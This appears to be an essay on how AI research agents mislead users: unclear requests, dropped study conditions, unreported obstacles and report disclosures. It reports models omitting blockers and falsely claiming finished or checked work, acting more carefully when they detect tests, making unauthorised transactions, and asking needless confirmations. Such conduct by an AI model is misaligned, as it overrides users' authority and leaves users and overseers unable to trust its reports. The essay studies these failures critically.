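Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the trouble of answering the question. Suppose choosing the wrong reading would waste an hour of the doctor's time. If the agent has a 20% chance of doing so, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so a one-minute question is worth asking. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is 36 seconds, and the agent should carry on without asking. A wrong guess does more harm if she never discovers it and acts on the report.

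To make this choice, the agent first has to notice that the request is unclear. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that lack necessary details, make no sense or have no answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

Another benchmark contains 100 questions that sound plausible but make no logical sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of them. GPT-5.5 Pro, which reasons for longer, objected to only about 35%, and Anthropic's models did best. Longer reasoning may help a model find a way to make sense of the nonsense, though a comparison of two models can't establish that. An ordinary unclear request is probably even harder to spot, because each reading makes sense.

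In Matsnev's method, an agent separately estimates its confidence in the next action and how much the request leaves unclear. If the second estimate reaches a set threshold, the software replaces the agent's chosen action with a question to the user. An agent can be confident in an action even when the request is unclear. For example, an agent told to "find me a shirt" may be sure that a particular shirt matches those words but have no idea of the right size.

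The method did better than one that asks for a single confidence number and keeps earlier doubts in the prompt. On household tasks, its F1 score was 36% higher on average. It had the best F1 score with all five models on shopping tasks and with four of the five on household tasks.

But half of the tasks in these tests were unclear by design, which makes asking look better than it would in ordinary use. An agent that always asked a question would get an F1 score of 0.67. If only one request in ten were unclear, the same agent would score 0.18. A developer would have to readjust the threshold for real users.

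Needless questions are a fault too. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking include one for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a habit it had found in GPT-5.1. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits before making consequential decisions. That is a reasonable policy for a long task if the final report lists the assumptions, because a user who missed a question won't otherwise know that the agent answered it for her.

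Written rules about when to ask for approval can greatly reduce unauthorised actions. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar files and accounts. Adding a policy on when to get the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Developers can list purchases and outgoing emails in advance as actions that need approval. Such a list is harder to write for research, where the choice that matters may be which patients to count as recovered.

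### Findings without their conditions

Scientific findings come with limits, such as who took part, what dose they received, when the study took place and how uncertain the result is. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding: dropping the limits on who it applies to, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into advice. For example, "relapse was lower among trial patients who took the drug" can become "the drug lowers relapse", and then "patients should take the drug".

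Most of the models broadened findings even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for models as for people. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, that ratio would imply 55% of the models' summaries, so they would be less than three times as common, not nearly five.

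A broader statement can be true, since a drug that works in one group may also work in another. Any summary also has to leave something out. The models are old, too, with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the newest. But incomplete answers remain a problem. The AI Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues examined in 2026 earned far fewer points for completeness than for accuracy.

The doctor's question shows how much a missing condition can matter. Suppose the report gives its finding in one sentence, "The drug cuts relapse by a third." The doctor's patient has recovered from her first episode of depression and can tolerate only 20 mg a day. The table adds an invented dose and date to the trial.

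| Missing condition | In the trial | For this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Adults with at least two earlier episodes | She has had one, so her risk without the drug may be lower |
| Dose | 40 mg a day | The trial didn't test the dose she can take |
| Date | Patients enrolled from 2004 to 2006 | Other treatment may have improved since, which would also lower her risk |
| Uncertainty | 10 points fewer relapses, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18 | The benefit could be small even for patients like those in the trial |

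Based on the one-sentence version, the doctor might well prescribe the drug. In the trial, it prevented 10 relapses for every 100 people treated. If 6 in 100 have to stop taking it because of a side effect, and the doctor considers this as bad as a relapse, the benefit outweighs the harm.

Suppose that only 15% of people with a single earlier episode relapse within a year. If the drug still prevented a third of relapses, it would prevent 5 per 100 people and cause 6 side effects, so the harm would slightly outweigh the benefit. Even those 5 depend on two guesses: that the drug works equally well after one episode and that half the dose has the full effect. If the doctor knew the conditions, she would have good reason to wait or look for a trial in patients like hers.

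An agent can lose these conditions before it starts writing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes a coding agent trained to work across several context windows through compaction, over millions of tokens in a single task. If such an agent has a window of one million tokens, it must compact its record at least twice during a task of three million. At each compaction, the main result nearly always looks important, but a condition such as "at least two earlier episodes" may look like background.

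Small losses add up when an agent rewrites its material repeatedly. Suppose it does so three times, and each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, independently of the others. Each condition then has a 73% chance of reaching the report, but the chance that all four do is only 28%. Keeping each number on the same line as its conditions, with a link to the passage, would make it harder for the agent to copy one without the other.

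### Obstacles the agent doesn't report

Agents constantly run into small obstacles, such as a missing file, a refused login or a test that won't run. They often work around them, which is part of why they're useful, but the user needs to know when a workaround changes the result. If an agent is comparing three trials and can't open the third, it may compare the other two and write a good report that doesn't mention the third. The error message is in the record of the run, but the user sees only the report.

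OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests, the new models failed more often than earlier models to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". The change was limited, since both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

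The decline followed an improvement. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to produce false reports, GPT-6 Astra had misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting. False reports included claims to have finished or checked something when the model hadn't. As with the missing charts, progress in one model didn't reliably carry over to the next, so a company that switches to a newer model should test again whether the model reports obstacles.

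OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce GPT-6.2's omissions, which suggests that the models can often report a blocker but don't do so by default. The risk therefore depends on the product. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for misleading reports without the standard instructions its own products use to prevent them. A company that builds an agent on the bare model may see rates closer to those in the tests unless it writes similar instructions.

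The measured rates could also be too low. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it detects a test, it will omit them more often in ordinary use than OpenAI measured.

Sometimes an agent makes an honest effort and still leaves the user with the wrong idea. In some of OpenAI's coding tests, the task didn't match the program the agent had been given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the program the task described from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, because the model tried to do the work and didn't falsely claim success. But a user who expected a small change to an existing program needs to know that the agent couldn't find that program. Otherwise she may replace working code with an untested imitation.

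Some obstacles never reach the model, as when a crash led the Magentic-One harness to issue its own answer. Instructions to the model can't fix this, so the harness has to report such obstacles.

### What a report could disclose

A short statement at the top of a report could cover most of these gaps. For the doctor's question, it might contain the following.

| What to disclose | Example | Who can supply it |
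|---|---|---|
| How the agent read the request | Adults with any number of earlier episodes | The model |
| What it read | Nine pages in full and four abstracts | The harness |
| What failed | The article on the second trial didn't open | The harness |
| What it inferred | That the benefit extends to patients with one earlier episode | The model |

The harness is a better source than the model for what the agent read and what failed, because ordinary software can copy these facts from the harness's log. A model working from compacted notes could omit a failure from the notes and then from the answer. The essay Hetzscholdt published also proposes that systems report what they read and that answers quote their sources. A program can search the file for each quotation, so a summary of a file the agent never received would fail the check at once.

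Neither measure would catch every omission. A log can show that a page entered the prompt but not whether the model used it. A quotation of the two relapse rates would pass the search even if the report left out the patients' earlier episodes. The model also has to recognise its own inferences to list them, and an agent that has dropped a condition may treat its broad claim as a finding of the trial.

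The main objection is that few people read long caveats. Readers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked citations on fewer than one answer in ten, and they might well skip a page of limitations too. Developers also have reasons to keep answers short. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers can score higher without being more useful. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost 3.5 points out of 100.

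Under that rule, a 500-character paragraph of caveats lowers a long answer's score by about 1.5 points unless its content earns points under the marking guide. Putting the conditions into the finding itself lowers the score much less. "In adults with two or more earlier episodes, 40 mg a day cut relapse over a year from 30% to 20%" is only 64 characters longer than "The drug cuts relapse by a third", a difference of about 0.2 points. Readers who skip the caveats also still see the conditions.

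A general warning that AI can make mistakes appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help a reader tell them apart.

Experiments on disclosure have mostly tested whether a system should admit uncertainty. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. The impersonal phrase "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. Li and Aral's coloured text lowered trust whether it marked high or low confidence, so some disclosures may also make readers doubt sound answers.

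Neither experiment involved telling readers about a file the system hadn't read or a search that had failed. Telling a reader about a specific gap may be more useful than expressing a general doubt, because she then knows what to do next. If the doctor learns that the system couldn't open the article on the second trial, she can open it herself.
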